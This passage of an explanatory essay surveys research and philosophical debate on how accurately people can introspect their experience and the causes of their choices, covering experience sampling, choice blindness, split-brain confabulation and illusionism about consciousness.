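| Left inferior frontal gyrus | more active | no significant change |
| Heschl's gyrus | less active | more active |

The reversal in Heschl's gyrus appeared in all five people. It also held when the researchers compared only the clearest cases: 20 moments in which three raters independently agreed that inner speaking predominated and 85 in which they agreed that there was none.

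The study had only five participants, and its two conditions differed in more than spontaneity. Someone following a prompt has to read it and decide to obey, which may be why the frontal area was active. The researchers also doubt that people who agree to say a word silently always do so, even when they sincerely believe they did. The study is therefore better evidence that requested inner speech is a poor substitute for ordinary inner speech than evidence of how the two differ.

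The study also lends the reports some support. The interviewers classified each moment without seeing the brain data, and if the descriptions had been pure invention, the moments of inner speaking should have looked like the others in the scans. But scientists usually associate the area that became more active, Heschl's gyrus, with hearing, while Hurlburt insists that inner speaking feels like something one does. The scans cannot show whether Heschl's gyrus plays more of a part in speech than scientists have thought or whether the participants were hearing words and calling it speaking.

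### Schwitzgebel's case against introspection

Schwitzgebel thinks that people make gross mistakes about their current experience even in calm and careful reflection. For example, most people he asks say that they see a fairly wide area clearly at any one moment, perhaps a square foot of the desk in front of them. He suggests testing this with an experiment by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which you draw a playing card without looking at it, fix your eyes on a point straight ahead, and move the card slowly in from the side at arm's length. You will probably have to bring it almost to the centre before you can tell a jack from a queen, because sharp vision covers only one or two degrees, about the width of a thumbnail at that distance.

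The card shows only what people can detect, and their experience might be richer, since the mind could fill in what the eyes miss. So Schwitzgebel asks people to let their eyes move normally while they attend to the parts of the scene they are not looking at. Most conclude, to their surprise, that the clear area is tiny and shifts rapidly against a vague background. He thinks they went wrong at first because they checked each object by looking straight at it. If they were right the first time, they are wrong now, and either way careful introspection has misled them about something basic.

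His other example is anger. When his wife says he seems angry about being stuck with the dishes again, he sincerely looks for the anger and doesn't find it. He thinks she is usually right, because she reads his face better than he reads his feelings. This case is less convincing, since he might be angry without feeling it. Hurlburt reports that a participant can realize on reflection that she was angry with her husband when the beep sounded, even though she was not experiencing any anger. Schwitzgebel asks whether we should explain every mistake about an emotion this way. We probably shouldn't, but he needs a case in which the anger was certainly felt, and his wife can judge that only from his face.

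Schwitzgebel has a plausible explanation of why people are nevertheless so confident in their reports. If I call a tomato blue, someone will correct me, but nobody can point to my experience and show that I have misdescribed it. Hurlburt makes a similar point, which he takes from the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Parents can teach a child to tell auburn from cerise by showing her examples, but they cannot show her a gloomy mood and a flat one to compare.

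Schwitzgebel accepts that "I'm thinking" is infallible but, because of cases like that of the man and his horoscope, denies that introspection makes it so. He also warns that "it seems" has two uses. "It seems to me that the Democrats will lose" states an opinion, while "the top line seems longer", said by someone who knows that it isn't, describes an experience. I may believe that a line looks longer to me when it doesn't look longer, perhaps because a textbook has told me to expect an illusion.

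The speckled hen example gave reason to think that a judgment about how things seem can be false, and Schwitzgebel goes further. He sees no reason why alien neurosurgeons couldn't make someone judge that he is having a reddish experience while suppressing the experience itself. Descartes's demon could presumably do the same. The victim would still be thinking, but he would be wrong about how things looked to him. Schwitzgebel concludes, contrary to Descartes, that we know the objects around us better than our experience of them.

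### The sceptic and the believer

For *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), Schwitzgebel and Hurlburt gave a beeper to a young woman they call Melanie, interviewed her about what she was experiencing when it sounded, and argued over how much to believe. She reported that before one beep she had been thinking about some flowers and had said to herself that they had lasted a nice long time. At the beep, she said, she heard her own voice say "nice long time" three times, with each voice starting slightly after the last. A sceptic can believe that Melanie was thinking about flowers and still doubt the three voices. She also thought that a broad part of her visual field was clear, which Schwitzgebel thinks is a mistake most people make.

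Hurlburt agrees with Schwitzgebel that people are poor at introspection when they choose for themselves what to observe, when to observe it and how to generalize from it. He argues that sampling avoids these faults because a beep sets the moment to be described and interviewers challenge the description, and that no known method disturbs experience less. He also avoids some questions, such as whether someone had a very faint image or none, because the difference is difficult, if not impossible, to tell. Schwitzgebel replies that people seem to describe beeped moments by the same means as any others, and he sees no robust evidence yet that training or careful interviewing corrects the errors.

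Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, suggest that the pessimists fail to distinguish being aware of an experience from being aware *that* it has some feature. Melanie might have been aware of what she was hearing and wrong only about the number of voices. The first kind of awareness resembles the inner awareness that Descartes appealed to in answering his critics. The distinction may protect that awareness from the pessimists' doubts, but a psychologist can record only what Melanie says.

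Much of the disagreement is about how much people's inner experience differs. If some people have thoughts without words or images and others do not, as Hurlburt's samples suggest, then both sides at the Santa Cruz seminar may have been right about themselves. Schwitzgebel finds such variety hard to believe. He argues that feet and livers vary only within limits, and that two people with similar behavior and physiology are unlikely to differ in their inner experience as much as separate species do.

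### Checking a report of experience

Schwitzgebel says he would have reason to change his mind if people who report a wide field of clear vision also had different eyes, or did much better on tests of acuity or visual memory. Either finding would suggest that their experience really differed. Such tests are the most promising check because they do not depend on what people say about their experience. But as the playing card illustrates, poor performance shows that someone cannot use certain information, and it takes a further argument to show that her experience does not contain it.

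Brain scans face a different difficulty, because nobody could look for the neural signs of inner speech without first relying on someone's report that it was occurring. This need not be a vicious circle. People first trusted thermometers because they roughly agreed with the sense of touch, and later used them to show that touch is often wrong. Similarly, if beeped reports, scans and test results came to agree well enough, researchers could use them together to correct a particular report. A study of five people is only a start, and Stephen Kosslyn, a psychologist quoted in MindBlog (2009), called experience sampling "a reasonable first step" that objective studies would need to back up.

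In his 2026 account, Hurlburt himself says that nobody has established the accuracy of his method or any other method of studying inner experience. He also says he has not managed to train others to use it as well as he would like, which makes it hard for independent laboratories to repeat his work. He has instead made the process public, with about a hundred hours of unedited interviews online, starting with a woman who believed that she had a constant inner monologue. For a workshop at the University of South Carolina in April 2026, he proposed that the audience interview a participant about her beeps rather than hear a paper. Outsiders can then see whether an interviewer is leading a participant, but not what the participant experienced.

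An experimenter can sometimes control part of the experience and check whether the report matches. In 1910 C. W. Perky, a student of Titchener's, asked people to look at a screen and imagine objects on it, such as a banana, while she secretly projected a faint patch of colour of the right shape. Apart from a few occasions when the projection went wrong, nobody realized that there was a real image on the screen. Some were surprised that the banana they imagined was upright when they had been trying to imagine a horizontal one. In a later version by the psychologist Sydney Segal, people imagined the New York skyline while a faint tomato appeared on the screen, and several reported New York at sunset. Segal had at first failed to repeat Perky's result, and succeeded only after getting people to relax.

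Perky's subjects wrongly thought that the banana came entirely from their imagination. They were mistaken about what produced the experience, but they may have described the experience itself very well.

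## Do people know how they reach their thoughts and choices?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people can be as wrong about what caused their choices as Perky's subjects were about what caused their image of a banana.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. In their best-known study, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people favoured those further to the right and chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. An account published in 1978 gives the shares as 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent from left to right, which puts the right-most pair ahead of the left-most by a little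 over three to one.

When the interviewers asked for reasons, people tended to mention qualities such as the knit, weave or sheerness, and nobody mentioned position. The interviewers then asked directly whether position might have made a difference, and almost everyone denied it, many with a worried look. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident, in a project meant to test whether the smell of clothes affects people's opinion of them. They guessed that shoppers look at goods from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen everything.

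In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When someone got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds the person typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Most said the idea had just come to them, and fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier also gave some people a useless hint before the real one. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

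Nisbett and Wilson think that people base such explanations on common beliefs about causes, rather than making them up at random. They suggest that a man asked why he enjoyed a party considers why people generally enjoy parties, instead of examining how he came to enjoy this one. He decides that he liked the guests, and checks that his worst enemies weren't there. His answer will be right whenever the real cause is one that most people would expect.

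Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a file on someone applying for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant and said how each detail had affected each judgment, while other people, who had not seen the file, guessed the effects. For judgments of intelligence, the readers' answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match), and the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. For how much they liked the applicant, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate explanation is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

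### What did the shoppers get wrong?

Nisbett and Wilson accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also say their studies do not prove that people could never report such processes accurately, for instance if they were interrupted halfway through or coached. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that Nisbett and Wilson's review was selective, and that its experiments do not hold up once we allow for the cues that tell subjects what an experimenter expects. The stockings question contained such a cue, since anyone asked which of four pairs is best will assume that they differ. Critics who reanalysed the job-applicant data with other statistical tests found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own processes.

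It is also unclear whether the shoppers were wrong about their reasons. Suppose a woman feels each pair in turn, and the last seems slightly smoother because it is the last. If she chooses it because it seems smoother, and says so, she has told the truth. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued similarly in 2014 that position probably affected choices only through the order in which people compared the pairs. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, objects that sceptics about introspection confuse the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding, which is what introspection is supposed to reveal.

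This is a good defence of the shopper's honesty and perhaps of her introspection. But she would probably assume that she would have picked the same pair if it had been at the other end of the table, which is quite likely false. People who ask themselves why they chose something often want to know what would have changed their minds, and here introspection did not help.

### Reasons for choosing the other face

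Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced the group, but not which shoppers it influenced. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect individuals' mistakes about their own choices. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the pictures face down, slid one across the table and asked why the participant had chosen it. On some rounds, he used a hidden second card to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected.

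Each of the 120 participants, drawn from students and the general public, judged 15 pairs, and the experimenter swapped three. The researchers left out two people who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed only 46 of these at the time, or 13 per cent. Including every swap that someone later claimed to have noticed raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. People did no better when the two faces looked very different. The researchers called this failure to notice the swaps "choice blindness". When they described such an experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said that they would have spotted the swap.

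People explained choices they had not made after an experimenter swapped the pictures they had chosen. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* describes a man who praised the earrings of a woman he had rejected. This is confabulation, in which a person gives a false explanation without realizing it is false. In a few cases people gave the reason for their original choice, as when a man looking at a solemn face said he had picked the woman for her smile. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between explanations for swapped and unswapped pictures.

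The similarity between the two sets of explanations shows that a confident and detailed explanation may still be false. Even if nobody could tell a forged signature from a genuine one, some signatures could be genuine. In the same way, the similarity does not establish the radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, on which people also make up their reasons for ordinary choices.

### Did they really not notice?

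A participant who noticed the swap may have been too polite or too puzzled to mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out, but Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues dispute this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They ran a computer version with 64 people, swapping 8 of 30 choices, and measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. The pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not participants said anything. Pupils can react to things people haven't consciously noticed, so this alone would not show that participants knew about the swaps. But Grassi and colleagues also found that participants had kept quiet about swaps they had detected.

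*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* reports three experiments in which people were more likely to point out a swap if the experimenter seemed unreliable. In another version, 88 people rated faces on a ten-point scale, and researchers later showed them some of their ratings changed by three points. They did not object to nearly 41 per cent of the changes, but when asked to recall their original ratings, they gave the false one only 3 per cent of the time. So at least some people who go along with a false outcome still know, or can work out, what they originally chose.

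The low rate of objections is typical. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, put the usual share of participants who notice the change at 20 to 35 per cent. The dispute is about how many of the others were really blind to it. The man who praised the earrings may have been covering up his confusion, but it seems unlikely that everyone was.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested whether people could do better with help. They repeated the card trick with the photographs the Swedish team had used in a follow-up study, again with 15 choices and three swaps for each person. For two of the swaps they only asked people why they had made their choice, and got results like those of the original experiment. For the third, they handed over the picture face down and interviewed the person about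 the choice before letting them turn it over. The interviewer steered people away from justifying their choice and asked them to recall what they had seen, heard and felt while choosing. After this interview, people detected 80 per cent of the swaps.

This large improvement shows that most people could still retrieve the information they needed to catch the swap. But the interview may only have improved their memory of the face, as a careful police interview might for a witness. It would also have given them longer to think about the face they had chosen before they saw the wrong one. A man who remembers that he chose the woman with short hair can reject a picture of someone else without knowing what attracted him. To test whether the interview also gives people insight into how they chose, researchers would need an independent measure of how they chose.

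### The shovel and the chicken shed

Some patients have confabulated after an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In most people the left half controls speech and receives what the eyes see on the right. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient, known as P.S., a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand, which the right half of the brain controls, chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The areas that produced his speech had received no information about the snow, but he gave a sensible reason instead of saying that he did not know. His case shows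 that a person can explain his own action sincerely and fluently without knowing its cause. It does not show how often other people do this, because very few have had the operation, which had cut P.S. off from the information he needed.

### Do we interpret ourselves?

Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know their own feelings, opinions and plans better than observers do, and denied only that they have access to the processes behind them. Peter Carruthers goes further, holding that we learn even what we judge, want or intend by interpreting ourselves, with the same faculty we use to understand other people. In the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge...* (2011), he says that knowing our own thoughts differs from knowing other people's mainly in the evidence available, since we can use our own inner speech and visual imagery,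 which nobody else can observe.

Suppose a woman silently says to herself "I'll take the train". According to Carruthers, she hears this sentence in her mind and takes it as a sign that she has decided, much as her husband would if she said it aloud. The sentence is not the decision itself. She is usually right about what she has decided, because she has so much evidence about herself.

Other philosophers think that we have direct access to at least some of our attitudes. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, for instance, proposed that the mind contains a mechanism that detects its own beliefs and desires without interpreting behaviour. Their view is compatible with everything that Nisbett and Wilson found, because people could know their attitudes directly and still rely on interpretation to explain what caused them.

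Peters (2017) sets out Carruthers's argument against relying on our sense that we know directly what we think. Experimenters can change the attitudes people ascribe to themselves by getting them to nod or adopt a certain posture. These people are interpreting their own bodies, but it does not seem that way to them. So even if we always learned our attitudes by interpreting ourselves, it would still seem to us that we knew them directly.

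This removes one reason to believe in direct access, but it does not show that we lack it. Carruthers's theory predicts that nobody will know of an attitude of her own without some sensory cue, such as a word, an image or a feeling. The unsymbolized thoughts reported in Hurlburt's studies would be a problem for the theory if the reports were accurate and nothing else gave the thinkers a clue. So the dispute depends partly on reports whose accuracy is in question.

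Carruthers does not deny that we are directly aware of inner speech and images, so even on his view a thinker can notice plenty without interpreting herself. His view casts much more doubt on the judgment "I have decided to take the train" than on "I am thinking".

### Thinking aloud

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the accuracy of a report depends on what the experimenter asks for and when. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 can say each step aloud as it comes to mind, without needing a theory of how her mind works. If the experimenter later asks why she did it that way, she has to remember, and if she cannot, she may guess. Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked for explanations afterwards, and about influences that their subjects may never have thought about.

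Thinking aloud would be a poor way to study thought if it changed the thinking. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies of nearly 3,500 people and found that thinking aloud made almost no difference to how well people did a task, though it tended to slow them down. Asking people to explain their thoughts did change their performance. Researchers who compared thinking aloud with later recall have found that people forget and invent a good deal when they report their thoughts afterwards.

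Even a perfect commentary leaves things out. The woman may say "six fours are twenty-four", but she cannot say how the answer came to her. Nisbett and Wilson describe a man who said he knew exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They reply that this leaves open how he remembered his uncle's surname, and that he had mistaken an intermediate result for the process.

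They are right that he had not explained everything. But if every step a person can report counts as an intermediate result, no report could ever count as a report of a process, and the claim that we have no access to processes becomes true by definition. It is more useful to ask which steps people can report. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, likewise suggest that much of the disagreement comes from different expectations. First-person reports may be flawed as complete and objective accounts of cognitive processes and still be useful for other purposes.

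### Choosing a home to rent

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people can report how they choose between options with several features. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table described each option by nine features, such as the size of a home or the quality of a film's plot. Afterwards participants rated how much each feature had mattered to them and said whether they had used any of three shortcuts: deciding by a single feature, giving equal weight to every feature they cared about, or noting which option was better on each feature but not by how much.

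The researchers then worked out which weights and method best fitted the choices. If a woman nearly always took the larger home, whatever its kitchen was like, the model gave size a heavy weight. They compared these results with what the participants had said. They also showed each participant's choices to an outsider, who was paid to work out how that person had been choosing. The five studies included 1,144 people after exclusions.

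| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between people's stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for outsiders | 0.63 | not tested | 0.32 |
| People who identified their whole method correctly (chance: 17 per cent) | 35 per cent | 36 per cent | 47 per cent |

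People therefore knew much more about their choices than Nisbett and Wilson's work would suggest. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. The average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

The comparison with outsiders is the most important part because it applies Nisbett and Wilson's own test. This version is harder than theirs, since the outsiders saw all the choices and earned more for being accurate. People might still have beaten the outsiders by knowing facts about themselves, such as that they hate small rooms, without introspecting on the choices they had just made. Morris and colleagues accept that their studies don't rule this out, but they think it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and outsiders did no better when they shared traits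 such as age and race with the person they were judging.

The conditions favoured accurate self-reports because the tables listed the features that could matter, the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and nobody secretly steered them toward a particular home. Even so, most participants got at least part of their method wrong, and some did worse than chance at describing how much weight they gave each feature. The researchers could not predict who would describe their choices accurately, even from questionnaires about how much insight people thought they had.

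The results are compatible with the stockings study, because people can often tell how much they cared about something they deliberately considered but may miss an influence they never considered. Morris and colleagues suggest testing whether people can report the effect of subtle visual cues on their choices, which would show whether introspection can also detect unexpected influences.

### Wrong about how, but still thinking

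None of the people in these experiments falsely believed that they were thinking. A shopper who said she chose a pair of stockings for its knit was comparing stockings, preferring one pair and giving a reason, all of which count as thinking in Descartes's wide sense. Believing a false explanation, as P.S. did about the shovel, also counts.

Believing "I chose these for their knit" or "I chose this face" does not make it true, and the same goes for "I am adding". The argument from seeming does not cover such beliefs, so experiments that show they are false do not count against it.

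The experiments do undermine some everyday inferences from how our thinking appears to us. If a reason comes to mind easily and feels convincing, that is weak evidence that I acted on it, since people explained choices they had not made as confidently as choices they had. If I was not aware of an influence, that is weak evidence that it had no effect, especially if I would not expect it to matter, such as the order in which I looked at things. Thinking that I would have noticed is not much better evidence, since most of the people who missed every swapped photograph said they would have noticed too. I have more reason to trust my account of how I weighed features I was deliberately comparing, though it could still be wrong.

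Going through the cogito may show me that my existence follows from my thinking, but it does not show me that this is why I believe I exist. It may seem to be the reason while I am following the argument. But I believed I existed long before I heard of Descartes, and I would probably go on believing it if someone persuaded me that the argument was bad.

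## Could the seeming itself be an illusion?

Some philosophers, known as illusionists, accept that things seem to us in various ways but think that phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, only seems to exist. Most people would accept that a shopper can be wrong about why she chose a pair of stockings, and that Melanie may have been wrong about how many voices she heard. But they would probably insist that it felt like something to be in the shop or to hear the voices, and that nobody could be wrong about that.

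### Is the way things seem beyond doubt?

A man who suspects that the lighting has misled him may say only that a dress seems yellow, not that it is. Someone might convince him that the dress isn't yellow, but could hardly convince him that it doesn't seem yellow to him. Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, attacks a popular explanation of this authority over how things seem, which he calls the Cartesian view of consciousness. On this view, the man is directly aware of a private mental quality, or quale (plural *qualia*), that really is yellow. If he attends carefully, he cannot be wrong about it, because the quale is nothing more than how it appears to him. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, quotes the philosopher Philip Goff as saying that "all there is to a feeling is how it feels", and that when you feel it, you know how it feels. The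 name "Cartesian" is a little unfair to Descartes, who thought that people often misjudge even their own pains.

Frankish's first argument uses change blindness, people's failure to notice even large changes in a picture if the screen flickers at the right moment. Suppose a car in the picture turns from red to green and a woman looking at it doesn't notice. If the color quality in her experience has also turned green, she is wrong about her own experience. If it stays red until she notices the change, then her noticing explains the quality, but the quality was supposed to explain her noticing. Frankish raises the same puzzle about searching a fridge for pickles. You don't see them, look again, and find the jar on the middle shelf. It is hard to say what your experience of that spot was like the first time. If it included the jar, you should have seen it, and if it was blank, you should have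 noticed the gap.

Someone who believes in felt qualities can answer that the woman's experience did change and that she failed to notice. They must then give up the claim that we know our experience perfectly, as Schwitzgebel already has, but they can still hold that we have experience. She may not even have misjudged her experience at any one moment, because she could have been aware of red before the flicker and of green after it without comparing them.

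Frankish's second argument concerns the brain. If qualia are something more than brain activity, the brain has to convert light into nerve signals and then the signals into qualia. For the qualia to affect what we say, it has to convert them back into nerve signals. This seems pointless, like copying a video by filming the screen instead of connecting the recorder to the source. And whatever detects the qualia could malfunction, as our other senses do, so it could not make us certain of them. This is a good argument against non-physical qualia, but it does not count against the view that the yellow quality *is* brain activity.

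### A trick of introspection

Suppose a performer seems to bend spoons with his mind. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, points out that we could revise physics to allow for his powers, explain them by known forces, or deny that he has them and find out how he does the trick. Illusionists take the last approach to phenomenal consciousness. They say that introspection gives us a partial, distorted view of complicated brain states and represents them as having simple felt qualities that they lack.

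The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compares sensations to the Penrose triangle, a drawing of a solid object that could not exist. Richard Gregory built a real object that looks exactly like a solid Penrose triangle from one angle. In the same way, according to illusionists, a real brain state looks from the inside like a feeling of redness. Frankish calls the properties that make it look this way "quasi-phenomenal".

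In his 2025 chapter, Frankish identifies experiences with patterns of reaction. When something yellow catches a woman's attention, it affects her beliefs, memories, emotions, speech and even her heartbeat. Her brain tracks these reactions only in outline, and the outline seems to her to be a simple quality that she cannot put into words. If she stares at a deep purplish-blue patch for a minute and then looks at a white wall, the wall sets off the same reactions as a yellow one would. The wall keeps seeming yellow even if she knows why.

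Weak illusionists accept that experiences have felt qualities, but deny that these qualities are private, impossible to describe or known infallibly, as they may seem to be. Strong illusionists, including Frankish, deny that experiences have felt qualities at all. Frankish doubts that weak illusionism is stable, because it is unclear what a felt quality would be without any of the features that made it puzzling.

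David Chalmers, who believes that consciousness is real and not physical, thinks that some weak version is almost certainly true, since our visual experience seems detailed all the way to the edges and isn't (*The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, 2018). But he agrees that only the strong version would solve the main problem of why brain activity comes with any experience at all, because it denies that there is any.

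Chalmers also sets out an argument that an illusionist might use:

1. We can correctly explain people's beliefs about consciousness in a way that is independent of consciousness.
2. If so, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

If weather balloons and wishful thinking could explain every report of flying saucers, we would have no reason to believe in flying saucers. Similarly, one might argue that we have no reason to believe in consciousness if we can explain our beliefs about it without mentioning it. Chalmers replies that a physicist could explain my belief in a table without mentioning tables, even though the table caused the belief. The explanation undermines my belief only if the table played no part. Chalmers thinks that consciousness may play a part in producing our beliefs about it, and that our direct acquaintance with it could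 justify them either way. He admits, though, that we seem able to explain an uncomfortably large part of these beliefs without consciousness.

### Two senses of "seeming"

The usual objection to illusionism is that an illusion is itself an experience. A man can mistake a coat on a door for a burglar, but if it seems to him that he is in agony, he is in agony. The philosopher John Searle wrote that, for consciousness, "the existence of the appearance is the reality".

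Frankish replies that "seeming" has two senses. "I seem to be having a greenish experience" can mean that I am having an experience that feels greenish, in which case there is a greenish feel. It can also mean that my mind represents me as having such an experience, so that I am disposed to judge and report that I am having one. Seeming in this second sense need not feel like anything. It is closer to how it can seem to someone that the Democrats will lose.

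Chalmers accepts this reply, although he rejects strong illusionism. Someone who thinks her whole visual field is sharp is under an illusion about her experience, but the illusion is only a false judgment and does not involve a second, sharper experience. A strong illusionist extends this account to all felt experience.

A judgment may still seem too easily changed to be what the illusionist needs. A voter can change her mind about the Democrats after reading a poll, but reading Frankish's arguments for illusionism does not stop a toothache from feeling like something. *How rich is the illusion of consciousness?* answers that, unlike an ordinary false belief, an illusion resists new information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after we measure them. Resistance of this kind does not have to involve a feeling.

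The article separates rich illusions like this one, in which the mind represents something false, from sparse illusions, in which it leaves something out and we draw the wrong conclusion. In a stage trick, a woman stands against a dark background with a black cloth over her head. The audience cannot see her head and concludes that she has none. Introspection may likewise fail to show us the brain activity behind our feelings, so we conclude there is none. A sparse illusion seems better at explaining why people think their feelings are not physical than why they think they have feelings at all, and the article argues that the illusion of consciousness is rich.

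Another worry is that beliefs are too coarse to explain the detail of experience, since people can see many more shades of red than they have thoughts about. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, replies to Jesse Prinz that the illusion could draw on the detailed information that the senses supply anyway. He admits that this is hand-waving, but it shows that illusionists need not rely on beliefs alone.

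### Is illusionism refuted by the cogito?

Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, argues that my knowledge of my own experience is a special case of the cogito. When I notice that I am angry, the anger is part of my awareness of it, much as the thought that water is wet is part of Burge's self-verifying judgment about that thought. So there is no gap between the awareness and the anger that would allow an error. A more cautious thinker might say only that she is aware of what *appears* to be anger. Balog replies that something that appears to be anger must then exist and, since appearance and reality are the same for experiences, so must the anger.

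The last step assumes what illusionists deny. Something in my wallet may appear to be a ten-pound note and still be a forgery. Similarly, an illusionist can agree that I am in a state that I take to have the felt quality of anger. She can even call the state anger, as long as this doesn't imply that it has that quality.

Balog's better objection is that illusionists cannot explain how we came to have the idea of felt qualities if nothing has them. People could form the idea of a unicorn from horses and horns, but the idea of how red looks does not seem to be made of simpler ideas. Frankish suggests that it combines a general idea of a simple, directly known quality with an ability to recognize a particular brain state. Similarly, a gullible guest at a séance could point at some cheesecloth and talk about "that kind of ectoplasm." This shows how an idea that feels direct could refer to nothing.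 But the guest had already heard of ectoplasm, and Frankish has yet to explain convincingly where the general idea of a felt quality comes from. He accepts that this is a major challenge.

If illusionists can meet this challenge, "I seem to see a light" still implies that something in me represents a light, whether or not the seeming feels like anything. The argument from seeming also holds, because none of its premises is about how believing feels. So a strong illusionist can accept the cogito, since something that misrepresents its own states has to exist, and representing is thinking.

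Descartes defines thought in terms of awareness, so the illusionist has to be careful about what "aware" means. If being aware of a state requires a felt quality, strong illusionism implies that nobody has ever had a thought. The illusionist should say instead that being aware of a state consists in having information about it that one can report and use. By this standard, even a zombie would be thinking. Descartes might object that he meant something richer, but his argument against the demon does not need it.

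Frankish thinks a report of how things seem can even be infallible in a way. He imagines a fire alarm that plays a recording of someone shouting "The fire alarm is going off!" The recording cannot be wrong, because playing it is how the alarm goes off. Likewise, a tendency to say that something seems yellow is a central part of its seeming yellow, so a person who sincerely says this exhibits part of the pattern of reactions she reports. But if she lacked most of the other reactions, it would be unclear whether she was right. The comparison works better for "I am thinking", since one belief is enough to make that true.

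Tartaglia, in *What is at Stake in Illusionism?*, argues that physicalist illusionists, who think everything is physical, give up the reasons for our judgments about experience when they deny qualia. If I close my eyes and judge that there is a vivid red patch, but there is no such patch in my mind or anywhere else, I have no evidence for my judgment. He compares the urge to make such judgments to Tourette's syndrome. He adds that people worked out physics from their experience, so if experience is so misleading, we should also doubt the physics that persuaded illusionists.

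Frankish answers that only the felt aspect of experience is illusory. I may be right that I am looking at a red postbox even if my experience has no reddish feel, and this seems enough to defend physics. Tartaglia's point about evidence is harder to dismiss. Illusionists need to show that we have a better reason to believe we are thinking than the man with the horoscope had for his belief. They can say that our brains reliably detect when we are thinking, even if they misdescribe what thinking is like. Similarly, a child who believes thunder is the sound of giants moving furniture can still tell when it is thundering.

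### "People sometimes feel pain"

Chalmers's main argument against strong illusionism is much simpler:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If strong illusionism is true, nobody feels pain.
3. So strong illusionism is false.

Chalmers calls his argument against illusionism Moorean, after G. E. Moore, who thought he was more certain of having hands than of any philosophical premise a sceptic could use against him. Someone who uses Chalmers's argument can grant that illusionism is coherent and has strong arguments for it, and still reject it because it is obvious that people feel pain.

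Illusionists can question what "feel pain" means. Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, holds that the appearance of special phenomenal properties is an illusion but we are right to judge that people sometimes feel pain. Frankish likewise accepts that something is going on in people who are in pain. If feeling pain is just whatever happens when someone stubs a toe and cries out, line 2 is false. If it is being in a state with a felt quality, line 2 is true, but illusionists deny line 1.

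François Kammerer makes this point in *How can you be so sure?* (2022). According to his abstract, as quoted in Closer to Truth's *Kammerer's Introspective Illusionism*, defenders of the argument cannot show that its crucial premise has the support it needs without begging the question against illusionism. Saying that felt pain is obvious does not help, because an illusionist expects it to seem obvious. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, it can likewise seem obvious that one of two equal lines is longer.

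We can check the lines with a ruler, but nobody has an equivalent for pain, so whether to trust the appearance depends on how strong the case for illusionism is. Moore's argument also begs the question against a sceptic, but most people reasonably go on believing that they have hands. Similarly, Chalmers's argument gives a convinced illusionist no reason to change her mind, but someone who has not been convinced may reasonably be more certain that pain has a felt quality than that physicalism is true.

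### Why is illusionism so hard to believe?

Many people find illusionism ridiculous as well as false. Chalmers once wrote that denying the evidence of our own experience is "the sort of thing that can only be done by a philosopher". Kammerer, in *Can you believe it?*, says that illusionists also have to explain this reaction, which he calls the illusion meta-problem, because the reaction is part of the illusion. By contrast, nobody thinks it crazy to say that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal, even while they look unequal. Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, repeats that explaining the apparent absurdity of illusionism is not trivial.

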